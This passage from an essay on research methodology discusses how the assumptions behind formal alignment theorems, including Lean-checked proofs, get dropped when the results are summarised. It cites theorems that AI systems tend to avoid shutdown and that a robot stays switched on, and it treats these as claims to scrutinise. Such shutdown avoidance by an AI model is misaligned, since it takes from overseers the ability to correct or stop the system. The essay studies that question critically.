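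*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) is about programs that can read each other's code before they choose how to act. Its proofs use only Lean's three standard axioms. In Lean, an axiom is a statement that the user adds for every proof, while a hypothesis belongs to one theorem and limits where it applies. A theorem can therefore have no added axioms and still make strong assumptions. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), on AI coding systems that improve themselves, also adds no axioms, but where a result has statistical content, the Lean version takes that content as a hypothesis instead of deriving it. The paper marks these cases and lists examples that satisfy the hypotheses, since a theorem whose assumptions can never all be true at once would be correct but useless.

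Someone also has to compare the formal statement with the one in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The post also looks at 290 papers that OpenAI released with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. Definitions need checking too, and there can be many of them. The statement of one famous theorem about finite groups rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions, whereas readers of *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* have to trust only ten definitions. In alignment, a mistake in the definition of "corrigible" could do more damage than a mistake in the proof, because Lean would not catch it.

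Such checks no longer require an expert in formal proof. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, reports that about ten hours of classes were enough to check with confidence that AI had formalized Taylor's own papers correctly. Large projects have also become faster. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in September, and that a team of 1,000 agents then reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours.

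These checks don't show whether an assumption is true of real systems. Lean can verify a proof that a robot with a non-negative V stays on at higher discount factors, but only someone who knows the drone's costs and customers can tell whether its V is ever negative.

### When a theorem leaves its paper

Readers often learn about a theorem from a one-sentence summary, which can omit its carefully stated assumptions. Pfleiderer's *Chameleons* (2020) describes how this happens in finance and economics. A model becomes a "chameleon" when its assumptions have dubious connections to the real world but people apply its conclusions there anyway.

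In *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers*, Foss (2014) quotes the central passage, in which someone called Q publishes a model and others cite it with the words "Q shows that X". This is shorthand for saying that X follows from Q's assumptions, but some readers start to treat X as a plausible claim about the world. If a sceptic then questions the assumptions, defenders answer that all models have unrealistic assumptions, or that X deserves to be taken seriously until data refute it. These answers let people treat the model as a description of the world while shielding it from criticism that the description is inaccurate.

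The sentence "Turner and colleagues show that AI systems tend to avoid shutdown" can be misused in the same way, because it omits the theorem's assumptions about patience, optimality and state-based rewards. A speaker may reasonably call these assumptions simplifications, but then has to explain why the conclusion should hold without them. It can help to ask which assumption would make the speaker withdraw the claim if it were false of real systems.

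Pfleiderer proposes filtering out models with dubious assumptions before anyone tests them or bases policy on them. Hatcher and Minford (2023), in *Chameleon models in economics*, disagree and would rather subject such models to rigorous empirical tests. This is reasonable where tests are possible, and Richens and colleagues did test their method for recovering world models on trained agents. But many alignment theorems are about systems more capable than any that exist, so researchers can't yet test their conclusions directly and have to scrutinize the assumptions more closely.

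### Questions for reviewers

Conference checklists cover part of this. In 2025, the NeurIPS checklist asked authors whether they had given the full set of assumptions and a complete proof for each theoretical result. Its guidance on limitations also told them to point out strong assumptions and discuss how robust the results were to violations. AAAI's checklist asked whether the paper stated all assumptions and restrictions clearly and formally. An author can answer yes to AAAI's question without knowing which assumptions the conclusion depends on. A reviewer could therefore add:

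- Which lines of the proof use each assumption, including those built into the notation or into a cited lemma?
- What weaker condition would be enough for those lines?
- What is the smallest example in which the conclusion fails without that condition?
- Do the systems that the introduction describes satisfy the condition?
- Does the abstract mention it?
- If a proof assistant checked the theorem, does the formal statement match the paper's, and what does it take as a hypothesis?

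Authors can usually answer these questions without proving anything new. Requiring them to relax every assumption would create far more work. Ten assumptions with one alternative each give 1,024 combinations, and testing the assumptions one at a time can miss cases where two matter together, as the hyperbolic formula and the endless horizon did. Relaxing even one assumption can take a whole paper, as it did for the off-switch game. The requirement would also give authors credit for easy changes that teach readers nothing, such as multiplying every reward by 5.

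AI makes it easier to produce relaxed versions of a theorem, but people still have to read them. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard et al., 2026) complains that most of the informal write-ups in OpenAI's release are impenetrable, and that many differ in subtle or significant ways from the formal versions. More general theorems also tend to need more definitions, which can hide the condition that matters, as the critic of the power-seeking theorems complained.

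A reviewer has good reason to ask for a condition to be relaxed when the paper claims its conclusion for a system that violates that condition. The paper can narrow its claim instead. For example, a paper that applies the robot theorem to delivery drones can either prove that the theorem still holds after a cancellation or limit its claim to deliveries that nobody can cancel.
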